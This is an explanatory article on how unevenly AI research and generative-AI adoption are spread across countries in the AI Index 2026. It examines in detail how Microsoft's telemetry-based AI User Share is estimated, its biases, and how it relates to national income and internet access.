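# The uneven global geography of AI research and adoption in the AI Index 2026

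## What the AI Index reports about countries

The AI Index is a yearly report on the state of artificial intelligence, published by the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI). A steering committee of academics and people from industry leads the work. The ninth edition came out on 13 April 2026, according to AIhub's *2026 AI Index Report released* (2026). It has chapters on research and development, technical performance, responsible AI, the economy, science, medicine, education, policy and public opinion. Charts in the research and economy chapters compare countries by the AI papers their researchers publish, the leading models their companies build, the money their start-ups raise and the share of their people who use AI tools. They show that AI research and use are spread very unevenly, and that the countries producing the most AI are often not its heaviest users.

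The Index grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a long-term Stanford project, and *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) dates its record-keeping to 2017. Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California and Raymond Perrault of SRI International, a research institute, head the committee. Most of its members work at universities, but some work at Anthropic, Google, JPMorgan Chase and Salesforce. Stanford HAI released the chapters of the 2026 edition in April. The complete report, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026), has a registration number from June and corrects the April text in a few places, including the adoption figure for the United Arab Emirates, so it is the version to quote where the two differ.

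### Who supplies the numbers

Stanford HAI collects little of this data itself. It thanks seven organizations for supplying data: Epoch AI, GitHub, Lightcast, LinkedIn, McKinsey, Quid and Zeki. The country figures on how many people use AI come from an eighth, Microsoft. HAI's researchers sort papers and patents by subject and ask conference organizers how many people attended. For most of the rest, they compile other organizations' measurements, and each supplier has its own definitions, list of countries and dates.

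Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), the chapter on papers, models and researchers, takes its data on papers from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of more than 260 million scholarly works. HAI uses a program to identify AI papers among the English-language computer science entries from their titles and abstracts. HAI found about 258,000 for 2024, the latest year available, up from roughly 102,000 for 2013. A country's publication share is the percentage of these papers that HAI credits to it, based on where the authors' institutions are. Almost two in five papers have no usable institution in the catalogue, and HAI files these under "unknown".

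In the country figures, adoption means the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute estimates this share, mainly from data that Windows computers send to Microsoft. Microsoft calls the estimate the AI User Share, while HAI's charts label it "AI diffusion" and give one value for each half of 2025. The Index also reports that 88% of respondents to a McKinsey survey said their organization uses AI in at least one business function. That adoption rate measures use by organizations rather than individuals and isn't part of the country ranking.

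The AI Index takes its counts of leading models from Epoch AI, a research organization whose staff choose entries by hand for a database of "notable" models. A model can qualify because it advanced the state of the art, is historically important or is often cited by other researchers. Stanford HAI cautions that the database does not cover all AI models. A model belongs to a country if at least one of its authors works at an institution there, so a model with authors in two countries can count for both. The 2026 edition uses a copy of the database from 12 February 2026, which lists 95 notable models for 2025.

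Quid, a data analysis firm, supplies the investment figures using two commercial company databases, Capital IQ and Crunchbase. Stanford HAI's *Economy* (2026) gives two worldwide totals for 2025. Corporate investment was $581.7 billion, which includes mergers, acquisitions, minority stakes and public share offerings. Private investment, a subset of that total, was $344.7 billion. It covers venture capital, private equity and similar financing for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. The comparisons between countries use private investment, which excludes money that governments put into AI through their own funds.

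The figures on people come from Zeki Data, a firm that identifies individuals from the papers, data repositories and models they have produced. Zeki has found 658,000 of these people, whom HAI calls AI authors and inventors, all outside China. Its country data cover 21 countries in North America, Europe, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, but none in sub-Saharan Africa.

The paper counts from these suppliers are for 2024, while the figures for adoption, investment, models and people are for 2025. At the end of 2026, the publication shares are about two years old, and much in AI changes within a few months.

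### The terms

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. GDP per capita, which is GDP divided by the number of inhabitants, is the usual rough measure of a country's average income. India has one of the world's largest economies but a low GDP per capita, because its output is divided among more than 1.4 billion people. HAI takes its GDP figures from the World Bank and gives them in US dollars.

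Adoption in Ireland rose by 2.9 percentage points, from 41.7% in the first half of 2025 to 44.6% in the second. That is an increase of about 7% relative to the starting level. HAI's chart shows the gain as "+2.90%", but all the gains in that chart are in percentage points.

HAI uses the World Bank's seven regions. East Asia and the Pacific runs from China and Japan through Southeast Asia to Australia and New Zealand, and includes South Korea and Singapore. India is in South Asia, and the United Arab Emirates is in the Middle East and North Africa. North America is in practice the United States and Canada, since the World Bank places Mexico in Latin America. Some charts instead use a looser set of areas that doesn't match these regions. For 2024, "Europe" has 11.05% of AI papers in one chart, and "Europe and Central Asia" has 13.52% in the next.

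Rankings also depend on whether they use totals or per-person figures. Zeki counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States and 6,610 in Singapore, but Singapore has more per 100,000 inhabitants (109.5, compared with 64.8 in the United States). China received about 98,000 AI patents in 2024, nearly three quarters of the world's total, but South Korea received more per 100,000 inhabitants (14.3, compared with 7.0 in China).

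Publication share and private investment are based on national totals, which favor large countries because they aren't adjusted for population. Singapore and South Korea, for instance, attracted almost the same private investment in 2025, but South Korea has more than eight times as many people. Adoption is measured as a share of the population, so a small country can lead as easily as a large one.

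### Six cases

The table shows the Index's three main country figures for the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, the United States, South Korea, China and its region, sub-Saharan Africa, and India. A dash means HAI gives no number.

| Country or region | Publication share, 2024 | Adoption, second half of 2025 | Private investment, 2025 (US$ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | – | 64.0% | – |
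| Singapore | – | 60.9% | 1.82 |
| United States | 7.29% | 28.3% | 285.88 |
| South Korea | – | 30.7% | 1.78 |
| China | 17.76% | – | 12.41 |
| East Asia and the Pacific | 26.42% | – | – |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.83% | – | – |
| India | 7.55% | – | 4.09 |

Only the United States has an entry in every column. The publication share column has gaps because Stanford HAI names only China, India and the United States in its chart of papers and groups all other countries under "Europe" and "Rest of the world". HAI has promised results for all countries by the end of 2026 through its Global Vibrancy Tool, an online comparison of national AI activity.

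The AI Index 2026 gives exact adoption rates for the thirty highest-ranked economies. China and India are not among them, so their rates must be below the 26.5% of Costa Rica, which ranks thirtieth. Both countries appear on a chart of adoption against income, but their points are not labeled with values. For Sub-Saharan Africa, the Index provides only a world map, colored in bands about ten percentage points wide, and a remark that use there is lower.

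The investment chart for 2025 has fifteen entries and ends with Sweden at $0.97 billion. The United Arab Emirates is not on it, so its total was presumably smaller. It ranks fifteenth in the cumulative chart for 2013 to 2025, with $4.24 billion.

### What the figures have in common

Stanford HAI reports a strong, statistically significant positive correlation between countries' AI adoption and their GDP per capita. Adoption is between 25% and 45% in most high-income economies and lower in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, where incomes are lower too. Some countries differ sharply from this pattern. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore have far more users than expected for their incomes, while the United States and Denmark have fewer.

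AI research is concentrated in a few places. East Asia and the Pacific has about 32 times the publication share of sub-Saharan Africa, and China's share alone exceeds Europe's. Stanford HAI credits 46 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024 to the United States and 41 to China, counting joint papers for both countries. Notable models and private investment are even more concentrated. The United States produced 50 of the notable models of 2025, China 30, South Korea 5, and Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom one each. Companies in the United States received about 83% of that year's private AI investment.

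Some AI work has become less geographically concentrated. The US share of the more visible AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, fell from nearly 80% in 2011 to 31.7% in 2025. HAI's editors say research as a whole is becoming more widely distributed.

Countries that rank high in AI research often rank much lower in adoption. The United States is first in notable models and private investment but 24th in adoption. China is first in papers but outside the top thirty in adoption. India, also outside the top thirty, has a slightly larger publication share than the United States. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore lead the adoption ranking, but neither is among the seven places that HAI lists as sources of notable models in 2025. South Korea's rankings are closer together, at third in notable models and 18th in adoption. Sub-Saharan Africa is near the bottom in both research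 and adoption.

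## How AI use in each country is estimated

*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how Microsoft turns data from Windows computers into an AI User Share for each of 147 economies. Its five authors work at Microsoft's AI for Good Lab and published the method in November 2025. The Index's values for the second half of 2025 come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), which uses the same method.

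Microsoft did not survey anyone to produce the figures, although Stanford HAI calls them "survey-based estimates" in the AI Index. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), which republishes them, correctly labels them "modeled estimates, not survey data". The Index paragraph that calls them survey-based also swaps two regional averages, giving Europe about 27% and North America 22%. Misra and colleagues report 27% for North America and 22% for Europe and Central Asia.

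A survey can cover AI use on any device, but its result depends on who answers and how they understand the question. Microsoft uses telemetry, which doesn't rely on people's memory, but it receives data from only some devices and has to estimate the rest. The results can differ widely. For the United States, a survey in the same chapter of the Index gives 53%, while Microsoft estimates 28.3%.

### From Windows computers to people

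Many Windows computers send diagnostic data to Microsoft, which removes names and combines the records. Microsoft says it draws on more than a billion devices, according to THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). The records show whether someone visited any of 19 AI tools. These include ChatGPT, Google Gemini, Claude, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and Microsoft's own Copilot, as well as some services with mainly national audiences, such as Alice and GigaChat in Russia, ERNIE Bot in China and CLOVA X in South Korea. According to Our World in Data, one visit during the period is enough to count as a user, so someone who tried ChatGPT once counts the same as a daily user.

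Misra and colleagues leave out people with less than 90 minutes of use in a month, or about three minutes a day. Readers disagree about what counts as use. *AI Diffusion or AI Visibility?*, a critique in the AI newsletter AIport, takes it to mean time spent on the AI tools, which would exclude casual users. Our World in Data interprets it as any activity that Microsoft can observe.

The paper's wording is loose, but its reasoning supports Our World in Data's reading. The paper aims to remove infrequent users because they would push the AI figures down. People who rarely turn on their Windows computer lower the figures because they add to the number of users, while any AI use of theirs may be on a phone. Removing them raises the figures, whereas requiring a minimum amount of time on AI tools would lower them.

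The authors summarize the calculation in one formula:

AI User Share = (share of Microsoft users who use AI) × (share of people with a desktop device) × (mobile scaling factor)

"Desktop" here includes laptops and tablets. The number of these devices in a country is estimated by dividing the number of active Windows devices by Windows' share of the market there, as measured by the web analytics firm StatCounter. If Microsoft counts 8 million active Windows devices and Windows has 80% of the market, the country has about 10 million devices in total. Dividing that total by the number of people aged 15 to 64 gives devices per person, which serves as an estimate of how many people have one.

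In rich countries this ratio can exceed one, because many people have both a work computer and one at home. The authors therefore rescale it. The country with the fewest devices per person gets a factor of 0.1, a country at the 90th percentile gets 1, and those in between get a proportionate value. Suppose the lowest country has 5 devices per 100 people and the country at the 90th percentile has 95. A country with 55 devices per 100 people then gets:

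(0.55 − 0.05) ÷ (0.95 − 0.05) × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.6

The calculation then proceeds as if 60% of the country's people had a computer or tablet. The factor is a position on a scale from the worst-equipped countries to the best-equipped, not a measured share of people. In this example, it also raises the lowest country's access from 5% to 10%. Misra and colleagues added the minimum of 0.1 because the estimates for such countries would otherwise be unrealistically low.

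Multiplying this factor by the share of Microsoft users who use AI gives the share of people who use AI on a computer or tablet. Phone users are then added using StatCounter's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic in each country, on the assumption that the number of AI users follows the same ratio. If phones generate one and a half times as much traffic as computers and 10% of a country's people use AI on a computer, the phone estimate is 15%.

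Adding 10% and 15% would count people who use both devices twice. The authors assume that using AI on one device makes a person no more or less likely to use it on the other. The share who do both is then 10% × 15%, or 1.5%, and the final estimate is:

10% + 15% − 1.5% = 23.5%

Only 111 of the 147 economies have an estimate of their own. The other 36, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa, have too little traffic or fewer than 2 million people, so their estimate is the average for a group of countries. Afghanistan, Tajikistan and Turkmenistan share an estimate of 5.15% for this reason, although Turkmenistan's GDP per capita is about 20 times Afghanistan's.

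The paper's country values also average data going back to late 2024, which evens out seasonal swings but understates current use where it is growing fast. The paper's table gives 15.4% for China, for example, while China's latest three-month average was already 20%.

### Countries where few people share their data

Windows users can refuse to send diagnostic data. In some countries, particularly in parts of Europe, the vast majority do, and the remaining users may not be typical. Misra and colleagues handle this by mixing the country's figure with the world average wherever the opt-in rate, the share of users who send data, is below average:

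Corrected share = c × (country's share) + (1 − c) × (world average)

Here c is the country's opt-in rate divided by the average opt-in rate. If a country has half the average opt-in rate, c is 0.5. If 40% of the users Microsoft can see there use AI and the world average is 15%, the corrected share is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 15%, or 27.5%. At a quarter of the average opt-in rate, it would be 21.25%. Countries with an above-average opt-in rate keep their uncorrected figure.

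This correction comes before the adjustments for devices and phones, so it affects every later step. The table compares two imaginary countries that differ only in their opt-in rate. Both have a device factor of 0.6 and equal traffic from phones and computers.

| Step | Half the average opt-in rate | Average opt-in rate |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft users who use AI | 27.5% | 40.0% |
| People who use AI on a computer or tablet | 16.5% | 24.0% |
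| People who use AI on a phone | 16.5% | 24.0% |
| Overlap to subtract | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| AI User Share | 30.3% | 42.2% |

The country with less data gets an estimate of 30.3%, about 12 percentage points below the other country's 42.2%. In the ranking for the second half of 2025, 30.3% would be 19th and 42.2% would be sixth.

Statisticians often pull estimates from small samples toward an average, because a few unusual users can skew them. But the world average is a questionable choice for Europe. Germans who keep their data private probably resemble other Germans more than they resemble the average Microsoft user worldwide. A regional average would distort the estimates less, and the method already uses one to correct extreme phone ratios.

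AIport objects that mixing in the world average flattens regional differences and undercounts adoption. The mixing lowers estimates only for countries above that average and raises them for countries below it. European countries hold 18 of the top 30 places in the paper despite the mixing, so some of them should probably rank higher. The paper's country table leaves out opt-in rates, so readers can't tell which countries' estimates the mixing changed.

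### Phones

The method assumes that the balance between phones and computers is the same for AI as for the web in general. People may well browse news and shops on a phone but write documents or code with AI on a computer, in which case the method overcounts phone users. It could also undercount them, because many people use AI through phone apps, which web traffic doesn't capture. The method requires numbers of people, but StatCounter's ratio compares amounts of traffic, so a small group of heavy phone users can raise the ratio without adding many users.

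DeepSeek's rise illustrates the difficulty of measuring AI use on phones. Misra and colleagues note that it became the top free app in Apple's US store in January 2025, and they credit its launch with a surge of AI use in China. Windows telemetry can capture the part of such a surge that happens on computers. They infer the phone part from general web traffic, also assuming that the relationship is stable over time. They acknowledge that these assumptions are "difficult to validate", but note that the scaling does not change the underlying desktop trends.

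The estimate is sensitive to the phone ratio. If 10% of people use AI on computers, the estimate is 19% with a ratio of 1 and 23.5% with a ratio of 1.5.

A cap adds another distortion for countries where most people go online by phone. If a country's phone ratio is more than 1.8 times the regional average, the estimate uses that average instead. Suppose the regional average is 1.5, which makes the limit 2.7, and 10% of people use AI on computers. A country with a ratio of 2.6 keeps its ratio and gets an estimate of 33.4%. A country with a ratio of 2.8 is assigned the regional 1.5 and gets an estimate of 23.5%, about ten points lower despite having slightly more phone traffic.

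Other parts of the method can inflate the estimates for phone-first countries. The minimum device factor raises the figures where computers are very scarce. The method also applies the AI habits of Windows computer owners to people who have only a phone, though in a poor country the computer owners are likely to be richer and better educated. Some errors therefore raise the estimates and others lower them, and the published data don't show which are larger.

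### Windows users and everyone else

Misra and colleagues use StatCounter's market shares to count Apple, Chromebook and Linux computers. These data don't show what people do on the computers, so the researchers assume that their owners use AI as often as Windows users do. If Mac owners use it more, Microsoft underestimates AI use in countries with many Macs, such as the United States. The researchers acknowledge a bias toward desktop computers and Microsoft's customers, and suggest adding data from firms that track apps and web traffic.

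The age limits are also inexact. The estimate is meant to cover people aged 15 to 64, because international bodies use that range for the working-age population and because few older people use AI. In one survey cited to support this choice, only 6% of Americans aged 65 and over had tried ChatGPT. But the device count, which is divided by the number of people aged 15 to 64, covers every active Windows machine in a country, including those of retired people and schoolchildren.

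### People who use AI on both devices

According to a footnote, people who use AI on a computer are probably more likely than others to use it on a phone, so the figures may be slightly too high, though the overestimate could be larger than that. In the example with 10% on computers and 15% on phones, the total is 23.5% if the two are independent but only 15% if every computer user is also a phone user. With 40% on each device, the total is 64% if the two are independent and 40% if the users overlap completely.

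If the computer and phone shares are right, the true figure lies between these extremes. The error goes in the same direction everywhere, so it should affect the size of the estimates more than the countries' ranking. Because of this error, an estimate of 60% doesn't necessarily mean that six people in ten use AI.

### Russia, Iran and China

Misra and colleagues warn that telemetry is limited in Russia, Iran and, in part, China, and that their estimates for these countries may be incomplete. They estimate AI use in Russia at 7.6%, about half the world average. AIport reports that Anton Gorelkin, a member of the Russian parliament, publicly questioned the findings because Microsoft has withdrawn from the Russian market.

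The choice of tools matters most in China. The list has several Chinese services but not ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, which has more than 100 million daily users and is reportedly the market leader, according to AIport. Microsoft estimates DeepSeek's share of the Chinese market at 89%, which is hard to reconcile with a rival that large unless the share covers only the tools Microsoft tracks. Official Chinese statistics put generative AI use at about 36.5% of the population in 2025, more than double the 16.3% that AIport quotes from Microsoft. Different definitions of use may explain part of the gap, but Doubao's absence alone is reason to think Microsoft's figure for China is too low.

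Many people also use AI inside other products. AIport's examples include Yandex's browser in Russia and Yuanbao, an assistant within the Chinese messaging app WeChat. Counting visits to a list of AI tools misses this use, as well as the use of AI systems that companies run internally. This affects the estimates for every country, but more so where large all-purpose apps are popular.

Virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a person's connection through another country, may cause some users to be counted in the wrong country. People in China, Iran and Russia often need a VPN to reach foreign AI services. If Microsoft locates them by their network address, it counts them in the country hosting the VPN server instead of their own. AIport does not estimate how many people this affects.

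The same gaps make growth rates uncertain. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) places Iran and Russia among the 15 economies where AI User Share is growing fastest, with increases of 31.4% in Iran and 24.6% in Russia since the first half of 2025. Where few computers report data, a change in which computers report can look like a change in AI use.

### Checks against other data

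Misra and colleagues compare their ranking with several others and find that their top five countries are all in the top 20 of three well-known AI indices, including Stanford's Global Vibrancy Tool. This only weakly supports their ranking, because those indices mostly rate governments, research and industry rather than use by the public.

A World Bank ranking measures AI use more directly, by counting visits to ChatGPT per internet user. It broadly agrees with Microsoft's ranking on Singapore, the United States and Canada, but differs on small economies, putting Brunei, Suriname and St. Kitts and Nevis at the top. The World Bank attributes this to a few heavy users in tiny populations, which is plausible, but it doesn't test the explanation.

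The remaining check uses Google searches for "ChatGPT". Sri Lanka, Peru, Nepal, Pakistan and Panama rank very high in search interest, which the paper presents as corroborating its finding of strong demand for AI in developing countries. The paper's table doesn't support this for Sri Lanka, where the AI User Share is 6.2%, less than half of India's. Even among people with internet access, Sri Lanka's share is 12%, the lowest of the six South Asian countries in the table. Searches may also reflect curiosity about a product more than regular use of it.

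None of these checks compares the estimates with surveys that ask people in many countries about their own AI use. Misra and colleagues say such surveys are scarce outside the United States. Web traffic is another source of data. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, uses data from the analytics firm Similarweb in *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, and Misra and colleagues propose adding data from Similarweb and other firms to their own.

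### Microsoft's interest and later editions

Microsoft has a commercial interest in the AI use it measures. It sells AI products, including Copilot, which is one of the 19 tools, so it benefits from evidence of fast adoption and from the paper's calls for governments to invest in digital infrastructure and skills. MediaPost's *Microsoft Cloud Services Surpass $100B* (2026) reports that Copilot gained 20 million paid users in a single quarter. There is less reason to suspect that Microsoft favors particular countries, and its home market ranks only 24th.

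Microsoft publishes the formula and the country results, so outsiders can examine the reasoning. They can't repeat the calculation, because the telemetry is private.

Microsoft has since moved from half-yearly to quarterly figures. The edition for the first quarter of 2026 still cites the 2025 paper for its method. The next edition, published on 21 September 2026, again covers 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). It keeps the earlier definition of use and puts the world figure at 18.8%, up from 17.8% a quarter earlier, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026).

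Microsoft lists internet penetration among its adjustments, but the 2025 formula uses the number of devices and has no term for internet penetration, so it is unclear how this adjustment is made. It is also unclear whether one visit is enough to count someone as a user. If it is, three months of data will include fewer occasional users than six, and the rise from the second half of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026 could be somewhat larger than the published figures show.

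## AI use and national income

People in rich countries use AI more than people in poor ones. Misra and colleagues ranked economies by GDP per capita and by AI User Share and found a Spearman correlation of 0.83 between the two rankings. The coefficient runs from −1, for rankings in exactly opposite order, to 1, for identical ones. If income and AI use were unrelated, a correlation this strong would occur by chance less than once in a million times. Stanford HAI cites this result and does not calculate its own correlation.

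### How the correlation works

Spearman's method uses only the order of the values. The table shows this method applied to seven countries, using Misra and colleagues' figures. Rank 1 is the lowest in each ranking.

| Country | GDP per capita | Income rank | AI User Share | Use rank | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | $1,365 | 1 | 9.65% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| India | $2,481 | 2 | 14.23% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
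| Jordan | $4,456 | 3 | 25.36% | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| China | $12,614 | 4 | 15.40% | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Kuwait | $33,730 | 5 | 17.71% | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| France | $44,691 | 6 | 40.93% | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Norway | $87,925 | 7 | 45.34% | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6. For n countries, the formula is:

correlation = 1 − (6 × sum of squared differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

For these seven, it gives 1 − 36 ÷ 336, or about 0.89. The result is below 1 because Jordan has a higher AI User Share than China and Kuwait, which are both richer. In the other 19 of the 21 pairs, the richer country has the higher share.

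The coefficient depends only on the order of the countries, so it doesn't measure how much AI use rises with income. It would still be 0.89 if Norway's share were 90%. To describe the size of the rise, Misra and colleagues draw a trend line on a logarithmic income scale, where every doubling of income covers the same distance. A straight line on that scale means that AI use rises by as many percentage points between $2,000 and $4,000 per person as between $40,000 and $80,000. An extra thousand dollars therefore goes with a much smaller gain in a rich country than in a poor one.

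In the paper's table, 22 of the 29 economies with a GDP per capita above $30,000 have rates of AI use between 25% and 45%, the range typical of high-income countries. Japan, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Slovenia are below that range, and Norway, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are above it.

Income predicts AI use much less well among these 29 economies, where the same formula gives a correlation of only about 0.49. Correlations usually weaken when the range of incomes is narrower, but some of the differences in AI use are large. Spain and Japan have nearly the same GDP per capita, about $33,500 and $33,800, yet their AI User Shares are 39.7% and 16.7%.

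Misra and colleagues thought that the flattening at high incomes might be a ceiling on adoption under current conditions. Later figures from Microsoft make that unlikely, since adoption exceeded 40% in five economies in the first half of 2025 and in ten in the first quarter of 2026.

Regional averages also rise with income. South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa average below 13%, well behind North America and Europe. The AI Index swaps the North American and European averages. The regional averages and the range of 25% to 45% cover the period up to June 2025, but Stanford HAI prints them beside country values for the second half of 2025, when most rates were about two percentage points higher.

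### How the method contributes to the link

The AI User Share depends partly on how many computers and tablets a country has, and rich countries have more of them. Some correlation with income would therefore appear even if computer owners everywhere were equally likely to use AI. Suppose 25% of computer users in each of two countries use AI, and phones and computers generate equal web traffic in both. If the richer country has a device factor of 1 and the poorer one 0.2, the method gives them AI User Shares of 43.8% and 9.8%, a difference due entirely to the device count.

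That doesn't make the correlation spurious. People without a computer, tablet or smartphone do use less AI, and a measure that ignored device ownership would exaggerate use in poor countries. Income increases AI use partly by enabling people to own devices, so device ownership belongs in the estimate.

The correlation between national income and AI use can't show that people in rich countries are more inclined to use AI than people with the same equipment elsewhere. Testing that would require comparing income with the share of Windows users who use AI, before adjusting for devices, but Misra and colleagues publish only the final estimates for each country.

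Shared estimates for countries with little data also complicate the comparison. Twelve West African countries, from Mauritania to Nigeria, all have an AI User Share of 8.71%, although their GDP per capita ranges from $643 in Niger to $2,260 in Ghana, so the data can't show any effect of income within that group. If the correlation of 0.83 includes such countries, it uses fewer separate measurements than there are countries, and the one-in-a-million probability overstates the certainty.

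### Electricity, internet, skills and AI

Misra and colleagues describe AI use as the last stage of a funnel. People need electricity to get online, an internet connection to acquire basic digital skills, and those skills to use AI. All four become more common as GDP per capita rises, and at any given income level, each is less common than the one before.

Microsoft gives figures for each stage in the Global North and the Global South, its terms for developed and developing economies. The table adds the percentage of people at each stage who reach the next, calculated on the assumption that all the figures are shares of the whole population.

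| Stage | North | South | North, as % of previous stage | South, as % of previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% | – | – |
| Internet | 90.1% | 65.7% | 91.8% | 73.9% |
| Digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% | 77.8% | 73.4% |
| AI use, first quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 39.2% | 32.0% |

The South falls behind most at two stages. Many people there who have electricity are not online, and fewer of those with digital skills use AI. On this reading, the step from being online to having digital skills makes little difference.

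That reading may be wrong, because Microsoft's source note describes the skills figure as covering internet users. If 48.2% is a share of the South's internet users, only about 32% of its whole population has the skills. Nearly half of that group would be using AI, compared with about 44% of people with the skills in the North. The South would then fall much further behind at the skills stage, but no further behind in the step from skills to AI use, so training would matter more than the table implies.

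The effect of internet access is easier to estimate because it doesn't depend on the skills figure. Dividing AI use by internet access gives 30.5% in the North and 23.4% in the South. If the South had the North's level of internet access and its newly connected people used AI at the South's current rate of 23.4%, its AI use would rise from 15.4% to about 21%. That would close a little under half of the 12.1-point gap. The rest comes from differences among people who are already online.

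Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to take part in the AI economy. In *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* (October 2026), World Bank economists argue that the technology itself is no longer the biggest bottleneck. For South Asia, they blame unreliable electricity, slow broadband and gaps in adult literacy. Even people who count as connected may therefore have connections too slow or unreliable for regular AI use.

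### Access or demand

Misra and colleagues argue that demand for AI already exists in poor countries and that the main barrier is access. As evidence, they estimate the AI User Share of the connected population by dividing a country's AI User Share by the share of its people who are online. In Zambia, 11.7% of working-age people use AI and about 34% of the population is online, so the connected share is 34%. The same calculation raises Pakistan's share from 10% to 33%.

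Among the 111 economies that have their own estimates, the 15 with the lowest internet access have between 27% and 61% of their people online. On average, only 9% of working-age people in these 15 use AI, compared with 17% across all 111. Among people who are online, however, AI use is higher in the 15 economies (23%) than in the others (20%).

If the calculation is right, low overall use can hide strong interest among people who are online, and cheaper and wider internet access would bring in many more users. But the calculation has several weaknesses, most of which inflate the figures for poorly connected countries.

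The connected share combines an AI User Share for people aged 15 to 64 with an internet figure for the whole population, including children. Zambia has a young population, and its adults are probably more likely to be online than its children. If 45% of working-age Zambians were online, the connected share would be 26%.

Dividing by the share of people online also magnifies errors. When a third of the population is online, an estimate two points too high makes the connected share six points too high. The minimum device factor (see the previous section) raises the estimates for countries with very few computers, which are often the countries with the fewest people online.

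Burundi's connected share is 55%, higher than Norway's, but Microsoft has too little data to estimate AI use in Burundi alone. The 55% comes from dividing 6.37%, the average AI User Share for a group of East African countries, by Burundi's internet access rate of about 12%. Dividing the same average by each country's internet access rate gives 23% for Tanzania and 66% for Uganda, which is higher than Singapore's share. These differences reflect internet access and don't show how Burundians, Tanzanians or Ugandans use AI. Misra and colleagues leave estimates shared by several countries out of their comparison of 15 economies, but the paper's full table includes the connected shares, and readers could easily mistake them for measurements.

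Even a correct figure would describe only people who are online now. In a country where a third of the population has internet access, that third is likely to be richer, more urban and better educated than the rest. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that newly connected people may have weaker digital skills or poorer connections, which could slow adoption.

Some countries have widespread internet access but little AI use. The paper's figures imply that almost nine in ten people in Uzbekistan are online, yet its AI User Share is 5.7%, lower than Pakistan's. Nearly everyone in Kuwait is online, and its AI User Share is 17.7%. Internet access can't be the main obstacle to AI use in either country.

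Income also affects AI use through education, jobs and language. In an earlier study with data from 2024, the World Bank found that people used generative AI more in countries with faster and more widespread broadband, stronger digital skills and more exports of digital services. Chatbot use was also higher where more people spoke English well. Young people use AI most, and many poor countries have young populations. Without this advantage, the difference between rich and poor countries would probably be larger.

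### Other measures of AI use

Web traffic provides a check that doesn't rely on Windows telemetry or device counts. In *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, Liu, Huang and Wang (2025) updated the World Bank's traffic study with estimates from the analytics firm Semrush for the 60 most visited generative AI tools. They divided the number of ChatGPT users by the number of internet users so that differences in internet access wouldn't affect the comparison.

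| Income group | ChatGPT users, % of internet users, April 2024 | April 2025 | Visits per user per month, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 17.3% | 24.3% | 8.0 |
| Upper middle | 4.2% | 5.8% | 7.8 |
| Lower middle | 3.9% | 4.7% | 8.2 |
| Low | 0.3% | 0.7% | 12.4 |

ChatGPT use also rises with income, and much more steeply than AI use does in Microsoft's data. An internet user in a high-income country was about five times as likely to use ChatGPT as one in a lower-middle-income country, and about 36 times as likely as one in a low-income country. Everyone in the comparison is already online, so this is strong evidence that lack of internet access is not the only thing holding poor countries back.

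The gap between richer and poorer countries is in how many people use ChatGPT, not in how much each person uses it. Users visited about eight times a month in both rich and middle-income countries, and more often in low-income countries. Liu and colleagues suggest that the few users in low-income countries are highly motivated, that ChatGPT replaces tutors or advisers they can't afford, and that some ask questions on behalf of others.

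Semrush probably understates use in poorer countries. It captures only part of the activity in phone apps, and its coverage is weak where people don't search with Google, particularly in China, which is in the upper-middle group. The pattern also holds when other tools are counted along with ChatGPT. Internet users in high-income countries visited the 60 tools an average of 1.9 times a month, compared with 0.5 and 0.4 times in the two middle groups and 0.08 times in low-income countries.

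The World Bank and Microsoft figures for the poorest countries are too far apart for both to be right. The World Bank count, by Liu and colleagues, is about 700,000 ChatGPT users in all low-income countries combined. Uganda alone has more than 25 million people of working age, so Microsoft's estimate that 6.37% of them use AI implies at least 1.5 million users there. Other tools and phone apps may explain some of the difference. Microsoft's figure is also uncertain because it is a single estimate shared by East African countries, and the minimum device factor may inflate it. The World Bank's count is probably too low, so the true number may lie between the two.

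The two sources also differ on some rich countries. Denmark falls below Microsoft's trend line, with 27% of people with internet access using at least one of 19 AI tools. In the World Bank data, ChatGPT alone is used by around half of Danish internet users, one of the highest rates in the world. The general link between AI use and income is therefore more reliable than any one country's distance from the trend.

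Liu and colleagues also tested which national characteristics are associated with growth in AI use between April 2024 and April 2025. With internet access and broadband speed held constant, a country with a GDP per capita 10% higher gained about 6% more new ChatGPT users per inhabitant. The result was similar for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and somewhat stronger for Google's Gemini. Broadband speed made no clear difference.

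The link with income was much weaker for Google's own website, and the researchers took this as a sign that mature services depend less on national wealth. However, they measured chatbot growth as the number of users added per inhabitant and Google's growth as the ratio of new to old traffic, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Countries that already have many users tend to add more, so the chatbot measure favors rich countries.

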